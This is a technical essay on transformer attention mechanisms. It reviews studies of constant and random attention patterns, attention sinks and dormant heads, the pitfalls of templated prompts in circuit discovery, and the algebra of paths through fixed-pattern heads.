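Patterns written by hand may be worse than the best constant patterns. In *Synthesizer*, Tay, Bahri and colleagues (2020) instead learned constant patterns through training. Their Random Synthesizer gives each head a table of numbers $R$, with one entry for every pair of positions, and uses $\mathrm{softmax}(R)$ as the pattern for every input. They initialize the table randomly, then either train it or keep it fixed.

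| Attention pattern | English–German BLEU | Language-model perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Computed from queries and keys | 27.67 | 38.21 |
| Constant, trained | 27.27 | 40.60 |
| Constant, random and untrained | 23.89 | 50.52 |

Training the constant pattern closes about nine-tenths of the BLEU gap between the first and last rows, and nearly four-fifths of the gap in log perplexity. Most of the damage in the last row therefore comes from the patterns being random, not from their being constant. The comparison is rough, because the language models ranged from 53 to 70 million parameters. The language-modelling data also consisted of separate sentences, so the models had little earlier text to retrieve information from.

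Badger (2024), in *Masked Mixers for Language Generation and Retrieval*, trained language models that replace attention with a learned constant matrix, masked so that no position receives information from later ones. These models learned more efficiently than current transformers when the context was shorter than 512 tokens, but not when it was longer.

### A random constant matrix

The most detailed comparison by task comes from Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* They started from the Llama architecture and trained three main versions of it. The standard version trains everything. Frozen-QK leaves the query and key matrices at their random starting values and trains the rest. MixiT, short for Mixing Transformer, has no queries or keys, and every input gets the same random pattern

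$$A = I + W - \bar W.$$

Here $I$ makes each position read from itself with a weight of 1, $W$ contains small random numbers that training never changes, and subtracting the averages $\bar W$ makes each position's weights add up to one. In the form used for the paper's stability proof, an entry of $W$ has a typical size of $1/\sqrt{nm}$ for vectors of length $n$ and texts of $m$ tokens. With $n = 512$ and $m = 256$ that is about 0.003, so a MixiT head passes on the current token's value almost unchanged and adds small positive or negative multiples of the other tokens' values.

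Attention scores in Frozen-QK can still change, despite its name, because they are proportional to $x_i W_{QK}\, x_j^{\top}$. Training can't change $W_{QK}$, but it can change the vectors $x_i$ and $x_j$ through the embeddings, values and MLPs. Frozen-QK therefore tests whether a model has to train its QK circuits, and only MixiT tests constant routing.

Dong and colleagues tuned the settings separately for each task. The table shows accuracy in percent, then perplexity, converted from the paper's log perplexities.

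| Task | Standard | Frozen-QK | MixiT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding two ten-digit numbers | 98.6 | 100 | 100 |
| Adding two numbers modulo 599 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Checking whether 40 brackets balance | 95.8 | 97.4 | 96.2 |
| Memorising random pairs | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Review sentiment | 90.6 | 90.9 | 92.6 |
| Finding the value paired with a key | 100 | 97.0 | 11.2 |
| Following a chain of repeated tokens | 99.99 | 96.7 | 48.6 |
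| *Perplexity:* Wikipedia text | 16.1 | 21.5 | 41.7 |
| *Perplexity:* educational web text | 21.1 | 23.6 | 59.1 |

In the key-value task, the model sees up to 30 random pairs and then one of the keys again. MixiT's accuracy of 11.2% is below the roughly 13% that a model would get by picking a value at random from the sequence, given that the number of pairs is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 30. MixiT seems to have learned which tokens are values but nothing about which one to choose.

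The chain task repeats the lookup. In "adcada", the final "a" last appeared before a "d", and that "d" previously appeared before a "c", so the answer after two steps is "c".

The models with perfect memorisation scores had more capacity than they needed, which hid a difference between them. Among smaller models, the standard version recalled all 262,144 pairs, while Frozen-QK recalled 69% and MixiT 67%. MixiT had only 8% fewer trainable parameters than the standard version, so its size doesn't explain its lower recall. Frozen-QK's attention does depend on the input, but it did hardly better than MixiT, so the standard version's advantage came mainly from training its queries and keys. Freezing the MLPs instead of the queries and keys cut recall to 19%.

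More heads helped MixiT on some tasks. Accuracy on brackets rose from 77.9% with four heads to 91.8% with 256, while sentiment accuracy didn't change. Dong and colleagues suggest that each additional random pattern gives the MLPs another mixture of the tokens. Suppose two tokens have the values 5 and 2, and two heads mix them with weights (0.6, 0.4) and (0.3, 0.7). The heads output 3.8 and 2.9, and because the weights never change, a later layer can learn to recover 5 and 2. With only one head, many other pairs would give the same output. Each added head helps less because, at a given model width, more heads means fewer numbers per head.

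Dong and colleagues attribute MixiT's failures to its lack of induction heads, which have to match repeated tokens. Frozen-QK, however, formed an induction head on the key-value task. A head in one layer attended to the previous token, and a head in the next layer attended to the correct value.

They also prove that one layer of Frozen-QK with enough heads can approximate any continuous function in which each output depends only on earlier inputs. They argue that MixiT cannot do this, because a head with a constant pattern computes a linear function of the text, and finding a match is not linear. The argument is right about the heads but not about the whole model, since MixiT also has MLPs. If constant heads copy every token of a text of limited length to the last position, each into its own coordinates, a large enough MLP there can compare them all with the query. The key-value result is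 therefore evidence about what a model of this size learns in practice, and it doesn't show that constant attention makes the task impossible.

Dong and colleagues' conclusion that good language modelling needs learned, input-dependent patterns is also open to question, because MixiT's patterns are random as well as constant. In the Synthesizer experiment, randomness caused most of the drop in performance.

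### Trained constants in a larger language model

In *Deconstructing Attention*, Xue, Moosavi and Aletras (2025) train language models with 500 million parameters whose attention patterns are learned but are the same for every text. They run a fixed second input through the model's own layers and compute all queries and keys from it, using trained query and key matrices. The values come from the real text. The second input is a set of random vectors in one version and a 2,048-token piece of web text in the other.

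They used these patterns in all 24 layers or in every other layer, with ordinary attention in between. For comparison, they also trained models that replace attention with an MLP, so no information moves between positions in those layers, and a model whose queries and keys come from the raw token embeddings. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, using passages chosen so that people need more than the final sentence to guess it.

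| Attention | Average accuracy, seven tasks | WikiText perplexity | LAMBADA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 51.9 | 38.1 | 22.9 |
| Constant in all layers, random vectors | 48.0 | 84.8 | 1.3 |
| Constant in all layers, web text | 50.0 | 79.1 | 1.4 |
| From raw embeddings in all layers | 49.4 | 79.9 | 3.3 |
| None in any layer | 40.0 | 993.5 | 0.0 |
| Constant in alternate layers, random vectors | 49.8 | 39.3 | 22.0 |
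| Constant in alternate layers, web text | 52.6 | 38.5 | 20.3 |
| None in alternate layers | 48.7 | 45.8 | 20.8 |

Using constant attention in every layer makes a language model much worse, even if training chooses the constants. In Xue and colleagues' experiments, perplexity more than doubles and LAMBADA accuracy falls almost to zero. They emphasise that the constant patterns preserve over 92% of the ordinary model's accuracy on the seven tasks, but random guessing scores 39.9, which is 77% of the ordinary model's accuracy. The ordinary model beats guessing by 12 points, and the two constant versions beat guessing by about 8 and 10.

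The raw-embedding model's attention varies with the input, yet the model does little better than the constant versions. Its keys can reflect only a position and the token there. An induction head needs keys that also record the preceding token, which an earlier head has to write there. A lookup evidently needs attention that can use what earlier layers have computed, not just attention that varies with the input.

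Constant patterns in alternate layers raise perplexity by only 1% to 3%, compared with 20% when those layers have no attention at all. Xue and colleagues also tried other arrangements of the random-vector version, and ordinary attention in a quarter of the layers was enough to keep perplexity near 40. When only the last layer had ordinary attention, LAMBADA accuracy fell to zero. Missing induction heads don't fully explain this, because a constant pattern can read the previous token and a single ordinary layer could then do the matching. Perhaps the model also needs later layers to use the result of the match.

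### Simple early layers

*The Routing and Filtering Structure of Attention* looks at first like evidence that early layers in particular can do with fixed routing. In it, Jamil and Kapadia (2026) split each head's table of scores into a symmetric part and a directional part,

$$F_{ij} = \frac{s_{ij} + s_{ji}}{2}, \qquad R_{ij} = \frac{s_{ij} - s_{ji}}{2},$$

and call $R$ "routing", a narrower meaning than the usual one. They then trained a variant that learns the directional part separately and has no layer normalisation. In its first layer, $R$ had an effective rank of 2, the lowest possible for a directional table, and the rank was highest in the last layer. The variant is a much worse language model, with a perplexity of 37.4 against 27.9 for a standard one, so its structure need not match that of ordinary models.

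In the more useful experiment, Jamil and Kapadia replaced softmax attention with linear attention in the early layers of ordinary 12-layer models. Linear attention needs less computation and gives position $j$ a weight proportional to $\phi(q_i) \cdot \phi(k_j)$, where $\phi$ is a simple positive function. When the models were trained from scratch, perplexity rose by 1.4% with the first four layers changed, 7.0% with seven and 11.8% with ten.

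Linear attention still compares queries with keys, so routing in these early layers is simpler but still depends on the input. Low rank doesn't make routing constant either, because a directional table of rank 2 has the form $R_{ij} = u_i v_j - v_i u_j$, where the numbers $u_i$ and $v_i$ can depend on the tokens.

### Which tasks survive

Across these studies, the outcome depends mainly on whether the location of the needed information varies from one input to the next.

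| Task | Where the needed information is | With constant attention |
|---|---|---|
| Adding numbers in a fixed format | In the same places every time | Survives |
| Relating neighbouring words in translation | One or two tokens away | Survives |
| Review sentiment | Spread over the whole text, in any order | Survives |
| Memorised pairs | In the weights | Survives, with less capacity |
| Value lookup, chains of repeated tokens | Wherever the matching token is | Fails |
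| Cross-attention in translation | Wherever the corresponding source word is | Loses 5 to 10 BLEU |
| Predicting ordinary text | Mostly nearby, sometimes at a distant match | Works, with much higher perplexity |

A model with fixed attention can also learn to check whether brackets balance, even though a bracket's partner can be anywhere. It can do this without finding partners, because it only has to check that closing brackets never outnumber opening ones and that the totals are equal at the end. It can get the running totals from sums over fixed positions.

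Fixed attention handles some retrieval tasks well and others poorly. Badger found that masked mixers beat transformers at matching a query to the right text among 8,192 candidates, by 70.6% to 50.4%. In this task, the model compresses each text into one vector and a separate step compares the vectors, so no head has to find anything within a text. Badger argues that constant mixing may even help, because it discards less of the text than selective attention does.

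Results for summarisation and dialogue were more mixed. The trained Random Synthesizer did worse than a transformer at summarising news, scoring 33.1 against 35.8 for overlap with human summaries, but it did better at dialogue on three measures out of four. Tay and colleagues suggest that summarising needs interactions between particular tokens and that attention based on those interactions may harm dialogue, but they didn't test either idea.

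### From learnable to used

An ordinary model may use input-dependent attention for a task even if a model with constant attention can learn that task. Training adjusts any component when doing so lowers the loss, even if fewer components would be enough, and the rest of the model comes to depend on the result.

A translation encoder can rely on a learned attention head even if a model retrained with that head fixed scores just as well. When Raganato and colleagues fixed the eighth head as well and retrained, English–German BLEU was 24.64, compared with 24.63 when that head was learned. But disabling the learned head in the original model lowered BLEU by 0.58, and by 0.78 for German–English. It also lowered accuracy on one test of ambiguous German words from 83.4% to 81.6%. For Vietnamese–English, disabling the head raised BLEU by 0.36, so that model did not rely on it, but we could not have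 told these cases apart from the retrained models' scores.

Disabling a head is a cruder test than giving it its mean pattern, but the mean-pattern results of Li and colleagues support the same conclusion. Fixing a quarter of the heads did little harm only when the model still had training left in which to adapt.

Models with similar scores can also compute their outputs differently. You et al. removed the feed-forward layers from four-layer translation models and retrained them. The ordinary model lost 1.8 BLEU and the model with fixed self-attention lost 3.2, although the two had performed almost equally before. The fixed model had apparently learned to rely more on its feed-forward layers, so an explanation of how it translates may not apply to the ordinary one.

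A constant-attention model's failure to learn a task supports a stronger inference about ordinary models than its success does. If an ordinary model solved the key-value task without using the variation in its attention, setting every head to its mean pattern would leave its accuracy unchanged and produce a constant-attention model that solves the task. So if no constant-attention model of that size can solve the task, the ordinary model must be using the variation. A failed training run is only partial evidence that no such model exists, since training can miss a solution. MixiT's failures are weaker evidence than those of Xue and colleagues' models, because MixiT can't change its random attention patterns.

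Successes with constant attention still help us judge benchmarks. For example, a high score on review sentiment is no evidence that a model routes information based on its content, because MixiT scored 92.6% without doing so.

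## Heads that look fixed on average but change with the input

A head can follow the same pattern on almost every text in a sample and still depend heavily on the input. Its attention may change only when a rare token or phrase appears, or the texts may all have the same layout, so the token the head matches is always in the same place. In both cases the mean pattern fits well, and an analyst who relies on it will wrongly count the head as fixed.

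### Attention sinks

Heads that respond only to rare content usually attend to an attention sink when that content is absent. The most common sink is the first position, which in many models holds a marker for the start of the text. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) measures how common this is by counting the heads whose average attention to the first token exceeds a threshold. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) sets the threshold at 80% and reports that 46% of the 1,024 heads in Llama 3.1 8B exceed it, as do 78% of the 16,128 heads in the 405B version.

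According to *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, the first token's key points in much the same direction as the queries, which gives it high attention scores, but its value vector is much shorter than those of other tokens. A head that puts all its weight on the first token therefore usually adds almost nothing to the residual stream.

Attention sinks may arise because softmax weights must add up to one. A head with nothing useful to contribute must still attend to some token, and attending to one with a tiny value vector adds little to the output. Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proves that some tasks require a sink, including one in which each sequence contains a single trigger token. At the trigger, the model must output the average of the tokens so far, excluding the start marker, and everywhere else it must output zero.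 A one-layer softmax attention model that does this with almost no error must put nearly all its attention on the start marker at every position except the trigger.

If the head gave ordinary tokens noticeable weight at positions other than the trigger, its value matrix would have to turn those tokens into almost nothing to keep the output at zero. The head then couldn't pass on their content at the trigger. ReLU attention, which sets negative scores to zero and doesn't require the weights to add up to one, can solve the same task with no attention on the marker.

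Experiments with gates also suggest that sinks turn off each head separately, depending on the context. A gate scales a head's output up or down, so it can turn the head off without a sink. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), language models stopped forming sinks when the gate depended on the current residual stream vector, but still formed them when the gate was constant or depended only on the position or the token embedding. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports a related result by Qiu and colleagues, in which a separate gate for each head cut attention to the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%, while a gate that applied one score to all heads left it at 30.1%.

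Barbero and colleagues propose that sinks also limit mixing between positions. Attention layers average information across positions, and after many layers the vectors at different positions can become too similar to be useful. Heads that keep their attention on the sink reduce this averaging. In Gemma 7B, changing one word of a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", disturbed the vectors at other positions much more when the prompt had no start marker. The researchers also trained models with about 120 million parameters on equal amounts of text cut to different lengths. Sinks hardly formed with 128-token texts and became common with longer ones.

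The two explanations are compatible, since a head that writes nothing also mixes nothing. But removing the start marker is a crude test of the second. In a small model trained with the marker always in first place, removing it raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. The model had stopped working normally, and extra mixing may be only part of the reason.

Some sinks do carry information. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) found two groups of sinks with similar attention patterns in image transformers. In one group, the sink's value was less than a fifth of the usual length, so the head wrote almost nothing. In the other, the value had a normal length, and the head added nearly the same vector at every position. The attention pattern alone can't show which kind of sink a head has.

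### Heads that stay dormant until something appears

If attending to a sink token turns a head off, the head should be active on some other inputs. In *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024) found a clear example in Llama 2 7B. On Wikipedia articles, head 25 of the seventeenth layer attends almost entirely to the first token. On program code from GitHub, its attention spreads over the text in varied patterns. Setting the head's output to zero considerably raised the loss on code but barely affected the loss on Wikipedia. An analyst who averaged the head's attention over encyclopedia articles would find an almost constant pattern, and replacing the head's attention with that average would barely change the loss on similar articles.

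Guo and colleagues reproduced this behaviour in a one-layer model with a single head. They generated sequences of characters in which each character usually depended only on the one before it. After any of three trigger characters ("t", "e" and the space), the sequence instead repeated the character that preceded the trigger. The MLP learned the ordinary transitions, and the head learned the copying. At a trigger, the head attended to the previous character, and at other positions it attended to the start marker.

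Their analysis also explains why the marker's value becomes small. At ordinary positions, anything the head writes makes the prediction worse, so once the head attends to the marker, training shrinks the marker's value. The smaller value makes attending to the marker less harmful, which draws more attention to it.

The Gemma 7B head that reads from apostrophes works similarly. Among the tokens that Barbero and colleagues plotted for this head, the start marker had the shortest value vector and the apostrophe had the longest. The head therefore writes very little by default and a lot when an apostrophe precedes the current token.

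Even induction heads, the standard example of attention by content, can look fixed on ordinary text. Li (2026), in *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, recorded attention in GPT-2 Small on 128-token extracts from a general text collection. Three induction heads, in the sixth, eighth and ninth layers, put 79% to 97% of their attention on the start marker. Li then gave the model a sequence of random tokens followed by a copy of the same sequence. The heads' attention stayed on the start marker the first time through the sequence, but during the repeat they put 84% to 93% of it on the token that had followed the current token's first occurrence.

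Li found the same kind of change in Pythia-410M and Llama-3-8B, using a measure of how much a head's pattern can amplify differences between positions. This measure tended to rise more on repeated text in heads with stronger induction behaviour. The correlation was 0.43 in GPT-2, 0.44 in Pythia and 0.18 in Llama, so induction behaviour accounts for little of the change in Llama, the largest model.

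### Ninety-eight inputs in a hundred

Suppose a head puts all its weight on the first token in 98 of 100 inputs and on a target token in the other two. For simplicity, assume the target is in the same position both times. The mean weights are then 0.98 and 0.02. On each of the 98 ordinary inputs, both weights differ from their means by 0.02, so the squared deviations add up to 0.0008. On each of the two exceptions, they add up to $2 \times 0.98^2 = 1.92$. The average of these sums over all 100 inputs is about 0.04.

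A head that puts all its attention on one position for half the inputs and on a second position for the rest has mean weights of 0.5 and 0.5, and its squared deviations add up to 0.5 on every input. The last column of the table gives the largest share of attention that each head moves away from its mean pattern on any single input.

| Head | Average squared deviation | Average KL | Largest shift |
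|---|---|---|---|
| On the first token in 98 of 100 inputs | 0.04 | 0.10 | 98% |
| Switches half the time | 0.50 | 0.69 | 50% |

By variance or KL divergence, the first head looks much closer to constant, although its only function may be what it does in its two exceptions. If it attends away from the sink on a fraction $p$ of inputs, its summed variance is $2p(1-p)$, which shrinks towards zero as the exceptions become rarer, however much they matter.

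Replacing this head's attention with its mean pattern would nearly disable it. On the two exceptional inputs, the head would put 2% of its attention on the target instead of 100%. Suppose each input has 100 tokens, and on each exceptional input the head lowers the loss by 1 at a single token. Losing that contribution raises the average loss over all 10,000 tokens by only 0.0002, far too small to notice in a test of overall perplexity.

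How often this mistake occurs depends on the measure used to rank heads. Ranking by variance favours broad averagers, so they are selected before a head like this one. KL divergence doesn't favour them, and the example head's value of 0.10 is well below the median of 0.30 for the heads that Li and colleagues selected by KL divergence in Qwen3-4B. Dormant heads may therefore partly explain why fixing the KL-selected heads did so much harm.

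### Removing sink heads

If a head usually attends to a sink token with a tiny value vector, deleting the head has nearly the same effect as replacing its attention with its mean pattern. Pruning experiments on sink heads therefore also show how much a model relies on the inputs where those heads attend elsewhere.

Sok and colleagues scored each head in four models by its average attention to the start marker on multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU. Removing individual high-scoring heads hardly affected MMLU accuracy, but removing some low-scoring heads reduced it. They concluded that high-scoring heads, which are most common in later layers, are dumping grounds for surplus attention. They then removed the highest-scoring heads together, without retraining the models. The table shows accuracy in percent before and after removal at a pruning ratio of 12.5%.

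| Task | Gemma-3-4B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Average of eight multiple-choice tasks | 64.8 → 64.1 | 64.9 → 64.3 |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 60.5 → 58.8 | 44.2 → 37.6 |
| Writing short programs (HumanEval) | 34.8 → 34.1 | 75.0 → 54.3 |
| School maths problems (GSM8K) | 39.2 → 26.3 | 86.1 → 31.7 |

Qwen's maths score fell by nearly two-thirds, even though multiple-choice accuracy suggests that the heads are redundant. At the same ratio, Gemma-3-12B's maths score fell only from 71.5% to 66.7% and Llama-3.1-8B's from 49.1% to 44.5%. At a ratio of 25%, Llama's multiple-choice average fell from 67.3% to 63.1%, while its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 7.7 to 20.6.

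These results have at least two explanations. The scores came only from exam questions, so some of the removed heads may have been inactive on those questions but active when the model works through a calculation. Alternatively, the heads may contribute a little everywhere, and the small errors caused by removing them may accumulate over a long answer. If removal added a 1% chance of an error that ruins the answer at each of 100 tokens, only 37% of correct solutions would remain correct, which matches the share of its original maths accuracy that Qwen kept. Recording the same heads' attention during maths problems would help to decide between the two explanations. In either case, the results don't support treating the heads as useless in general.

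In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) chose which heads to switch off separately for each input in 14 models. On average, they could switch off 12% of heads and keep MMLU accuracy within 1% of the original. When they chose heads by their attention to the first token, they could switch off less than 5%. The comparison somewhat favors the alternative scores, because the 12% comes from the best of eleven for each model. But one of those scores, the average length of a head's output relative to others in its layer, was among the three best in 13 of the 14 models.

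Which heads looked inactive also depended on the task. In one OLMo-2 model, the researchers set a threshold on first-token attention that flagged 15% of heads as inactive. On MMLU questions, the flagged heads were mostly in later layers, including over 60% of the heads in one later layer. On questions about everyday physics, they included more than half the heads in one early layer. A sink pattern on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence about what the head does on another. The distribution of flagged heads was much more stable when the researchers used output length instead of first-token attention.

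### When every prompt has the same layout

The second kind of false positive can occur without rare events, when all the prompts are built from the same template. Researchers often use such prompts because their uniformity makes it easier to search for a circuit, a small set of components and connections that reproduces the model's behaviour on a task. In the Greater-Than task, a typical prompt is "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", and the model should continue with a number above 41. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* that all the prompts in this dataset have the same number of tokens, and that each position has the same meaning in every prompt.

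On such a dataset, a head that finds the starting year by its content has the same pattern as a head that always reads from that position. Both have zero variance if they put all their weight there, and a constant pattern can replace either one without hurting performance.

Haklay and colleagues were mainly concerned that automatic methods for finding circuits usually add up a connection's importance over all positions, so a positive effect at one position can cancel a negative effect at another. They tested this in GPT-2 Small on completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Allowing such cancellation changed 17% of the connections ranked in the top 1%, whereas using a different sample of prompts changed only 4%. Scoring each position separately produced much smaller circuits that matched the model equally well.

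To do this with prompts of varying length, they label stretches of text by role. "War" and "Black Plague" both count as the subject, although one is longer. This helps separate positional from symbolic heads, because a longer subject moves the year to a later position. But the words between the year and the end of the prompt stay the same, so the method still can't distinguish between a head that follows the year and one that reads a fixed number of tokens back from the end. The method also requires the roles to come in the same order in every prompt, so it can't test whether a head follows a role that moves to a different place in the order.

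The same ambiguity affects prompts designed to reveal induction heads. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses sequences of 21 tokens: five random tokens, the target, ten distractors, and the first five tokens again. The model must then output the target. An induction head reads exactly 15 tokens back from every position in the repeated part, so its pattern there is the same on all these prompts. The same is true of Li's repeated sequences whenever the repeated part has a constant length. An induction head can therefore seem to always read the first token when tested on ordinary prose, and to always read a fixed distance back when tested on repeated text.

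The circuit study did include a useful control. In a second version of each prompt, the researchers replaced the repeated tokens with random ones and left the target where it was. A model that copied the token 15 places back would give the same answer to both versions, so comparing the answers would expose a shortcut that recording attention only on the original prompts would not.

Using several templates reduces the ambiguity, but *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that rewording a prompt can change which circuit a model uses for the same task. A head that is important with one template may therefore be dormant with another. The paper concludes that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because the number of possible templates is unlimited.

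However, different circuits can perform the same computation. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, using groups of tokens that differed in how common they were in the training data. The circuits contained different connections, but each generally worked on the other groups too. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most groups were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Even repeated extractions with equally common tokens gave different circuits. The study kept the prompt template constant, so it doesn't show that circuits also transfer between templates. It does show that comparing lists of components isn't enough to tell whether the computation differs, and that researchers need to run the circuit from one condition on prompts from another.

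### Checks that separate the cases

An analyst can only notice exceptions that appear in the sample. Li and colleagues used 32 texts for their small models, and if a trigger occurs in 2% of texts, a sample that size has a 52% chance of containing none. The 512 texts they used for Qwen would almost certainly include some, but would still have a 60% chance of missing a trigger that occurs in one text in a thousand. Choosing texts from different domains, as Guo and colleagues did with code and articles, can be more effective than collecting more of the same kind.

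The largest deviations from the mean pattern in a sample are more informative than the average deviation. In the 98-of-100 example, the head moves 98% of its attention away from the mean pattern on each of the two exceptions, and reading those inputs would probably show what triggers it. But some large deviations barely change the head's output. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) notes that punctuation marks can also act as sinks, and recommends identifying sinks by high attention together with short value vectors. A head that moves its attention from the start marker to a full stop with an equally short value vector still writes almost nothing. Comparing the head's actual output with its output under the mean pattern identifies these cases.

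Permuting tokens can show whether a head's attention depends on content, but only on inputs where the head is active. When a head attends mostly to the start marker, which stays in place, swapping other tokens moves only the small remainder of its attention. An analyst should first find the inputs where the head is active, then permute their tokens. For the apostrophe head, this would mean moving the apostrophe and checking whether the head becomes active at the token that now follows it.

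For templated prompts, the most useful change is to vary the distance between the source token and the position that attends to it. When random sequences of 10, 20 and 30 tokens are repeated, an induction head attends 9, 19 and 29 tokens back, while a positional head with a fixed offset always attends the same distance back. A replacement test can use the same variation by applying the mean attention pattern from one template to another. If the head is active on both templates but the replacement raises the loss only on the second, the head's attention looked fixed because of the first template's layout.

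Finally, the analyst can fix the head's pattern and measure the loss on the tokens where its attention normally differs most from the mean, using a random set of other tokens for comparison. In the worked example, fixing the pattern raises the loss by 0.0002 averaged over all tokens, but by about 1 at the two tokens where the head matters.

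## The argument that fixed routing makes circuits easier to analyse

Anyone who wants to explain a transformer from its weights has reason to hope that much of its routing is fixed. The reasoning builds on the framework of Elhage and colleagues and has four premises:

1. A head with a constant pattern is a linear map of the residual stream.
2. Such heads compose by multiplication, so a stack of them is a sum of separate paths from input to output.
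3. The paths are few enough and simple enough for a person to read.
4. A path read from the weights describes what the model does on every input, not just on one prompt.

The algebra behind the first two premises is exact for a model made only of attention heads. The difficulties come from the other parts of real models and from the size of the result.

### One head as a linear map

Leave out layer normalisation for the moment, and stack the residual stream vectors of a text as the rows of a matrix $X$. A head's output at position $i$ is $\sum_j a_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}$, so its output at all positions is

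$$H(X) = A\,X\,W_{OV}.$$

The attention pattern $A$ mixes positions, and $W_{OV}$ transforms each position's vector separately. In an ordinary head, $A$ depends on $X$, so the output is not a linear function of $X$. Doubling every vector quadruples the attention scores, for example, which usually changes the weights. If $A$ is constant, doubling $X$ exactly doubles the output, and for any two inputs

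$$H(X + Y) = H(X) + H(Y).$$

This additivity is useful because the residual stream is the sum of the embeddings and the outputs of all earlier components. An analyst can therefore work out how each component affects a constant head without considering the others.

The map is also much simpler than an arbitrary linear map. GPT-2 Small represents a text of 1,024 tokens with 786,432 numbers, and an arbitrary linear map on those numbers has over 600 billion entries. A constant head needs only 524,800 attention weights and an OV matrix of rank at most 64.

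Layer normalisation spoils the linearity. If $r_j$ is the stream vector at position $j$ with its mean subtracted, and $\sigma_j$ is its standard deviation, the head actually computes

$$\text{out}_i = \sum_j \frac{a_{ij}}{\sigma_j}\, r_j W_{OV}.$$

The effective weight on position $j$ is $a_{ij}/\sigma_j$, which varies with the text even if $a_{ij}$ doesn't. This is a minor problem in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, because the residual stream there contains only a token embedding and a position embedding, and the analyst can tabulate the normalised vector for each combination. In later layers, $\sigma_j$ depends on everything earlier components wrote at position $j$, so their contributions are no longer fully separate.

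Elhage and colleagues left normalisation out of their equations. They expected that models could use batch normalisation instead, whose scaling can be merged into the neighbouring weights.

### Two heads in sequence

Take an attention-only model with two layers and one constant head in each. Write $A_1$ and $A_2$ for the patterns, and $W_1$ and $W_2$ for the OV matrices. The first layer turns $X$ into $X + A_1 X W_1$. The second layer applies its own head to that sum and adds the result:

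$$X + A_1 X W_1 + A_2 X W_2 + A_2 A_1\, X\, W_1 W_2.$$

Multiplying by the unembedding matrix gives the logits. Each of the four terms is a path through the model. The input can go straight to the output, pass through one of the two heads, or pass through both. Elhage and colleagues call the last path a virtual attention head, because it has the form of a single head with pattern $A_2 A_1$ and OV matrix $W_1 W_2$.

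Suppose both heads attend only to the previous token, and the first position attends to itself. For the four tokens "the cat sat down", the pattern $P$ of each head and the pattern $P^2$ of the virtual head are

$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0&0\\ 1&0&0&0\\ 0&1&0&0\\ 0&0&1&0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad P^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0&0\\ 1&0&0&0\\ 1&0&0&0\\ 0&1&0&0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

In the last row of $P$, "down" reads from "sat". In the last row of $P^2$, it reads from "cat", two tokens back, although neither head ever attends that far. From the third position on, the model's final vector is

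$$x_i + x_{i-1}(W_1 + W_2) + x_{i-2} W_1 W_2.$$

The two single-head paths merge because they read from the same position. If each head instead put 80% of its attention on the previous token and 20% on the current one, the virtual head would put 64% on the token two back, 32% on the previous token and 4% on the current one.

Elhage and colleagues often saw previous-token heads but no heads that attended two tokens back, and they suggest that virtual heads may already supply that information. Their measurements offer little support for this idea. To test how much paths of each length contributed in a two-layer model, they held its attention patterns at their recorded values and reran it with the longer paths removed. Virtual heads had only a small effect on the loss, though the researchers think these heads could matter more in larger models.

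Constant attention patterns shorten the algebra. Taylor (2024), in *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability*, counts ten terms for a two-layer attention-only model, because the first layer can affect the second layer's queries, keys and values, separately or in combination. That expansion is approximate, since a softmax doesn't act separately on the parts of a sum. If the patterns are constant, queries and keys drop out, only the four terms above remain, and the expansion is exact.

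A constant head is also helpful when the head that reads from it is not constant. Suppose the first layer contains a previous-token head, and the second contains an induction head. The key at position $j$ then includes information about the token at $j-1$, and apart from the usual scaling, the corresponding part of the score is

$$x_i\, W_{QK} W_1^{\top}\, x_{j-1}^{\top}.$$

If this expression is large when the two tokens are identical, the induction head attends to the token after an earlier copy of the current token. The first head's attention pattern appears here only as the subscript $j-1$. If that head's source position depended on content, the subscript would vary with the text, and we could not determine from the weights alone which tokens the induction head compares.

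### How many paths there are

With $H$ constant heads in each of $L$ layers, a path can skip a layer or go through any one of its heads, so there are $(H+1)^L$ paths. With 12 heads per layer, as in GPT-2 Small, two layers have 169 paths and all twelve layers have about 23 trillion.

Most of these paths might contribute almost nothing, and Taylor says the expansion is useful only if relatively few terms account for most of the output. One reason to expect this is that each head reads from and writes to a small part of the residual stream, so heads in different layers can avoid interacting. But the 12 heads in each layer of GPT-2 Small have 64 dimensions each, so together they can fill all 768 dimensions of the stream. Taylor therefore notes that if heads make sizeable contributions, a fair number must interact with heads in the previous layer.

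Broad attention patterns add to the problem. Two previous-token heads in sequence connect each position to one source by one route. If each head instead spreads its attention over the current token and the 49 before it, 2,500 routes lead to each position, from 99 possible sources. These routes still count as a single path in the expansion, with a constant attention pattern.

In a fully linear model, the analyst could add all the paths together without listing them. For each pair of positions, the sum is a table showing how much every possible token at one position raises or lowers the logit of every possible next token at the other. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, such a table has 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues faced tables of this size for single heads in one-layer models. They compare their understanding of these models to understanding a huge linear regression, where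 the algorithm is clear but the whole is too large to hold in mind.

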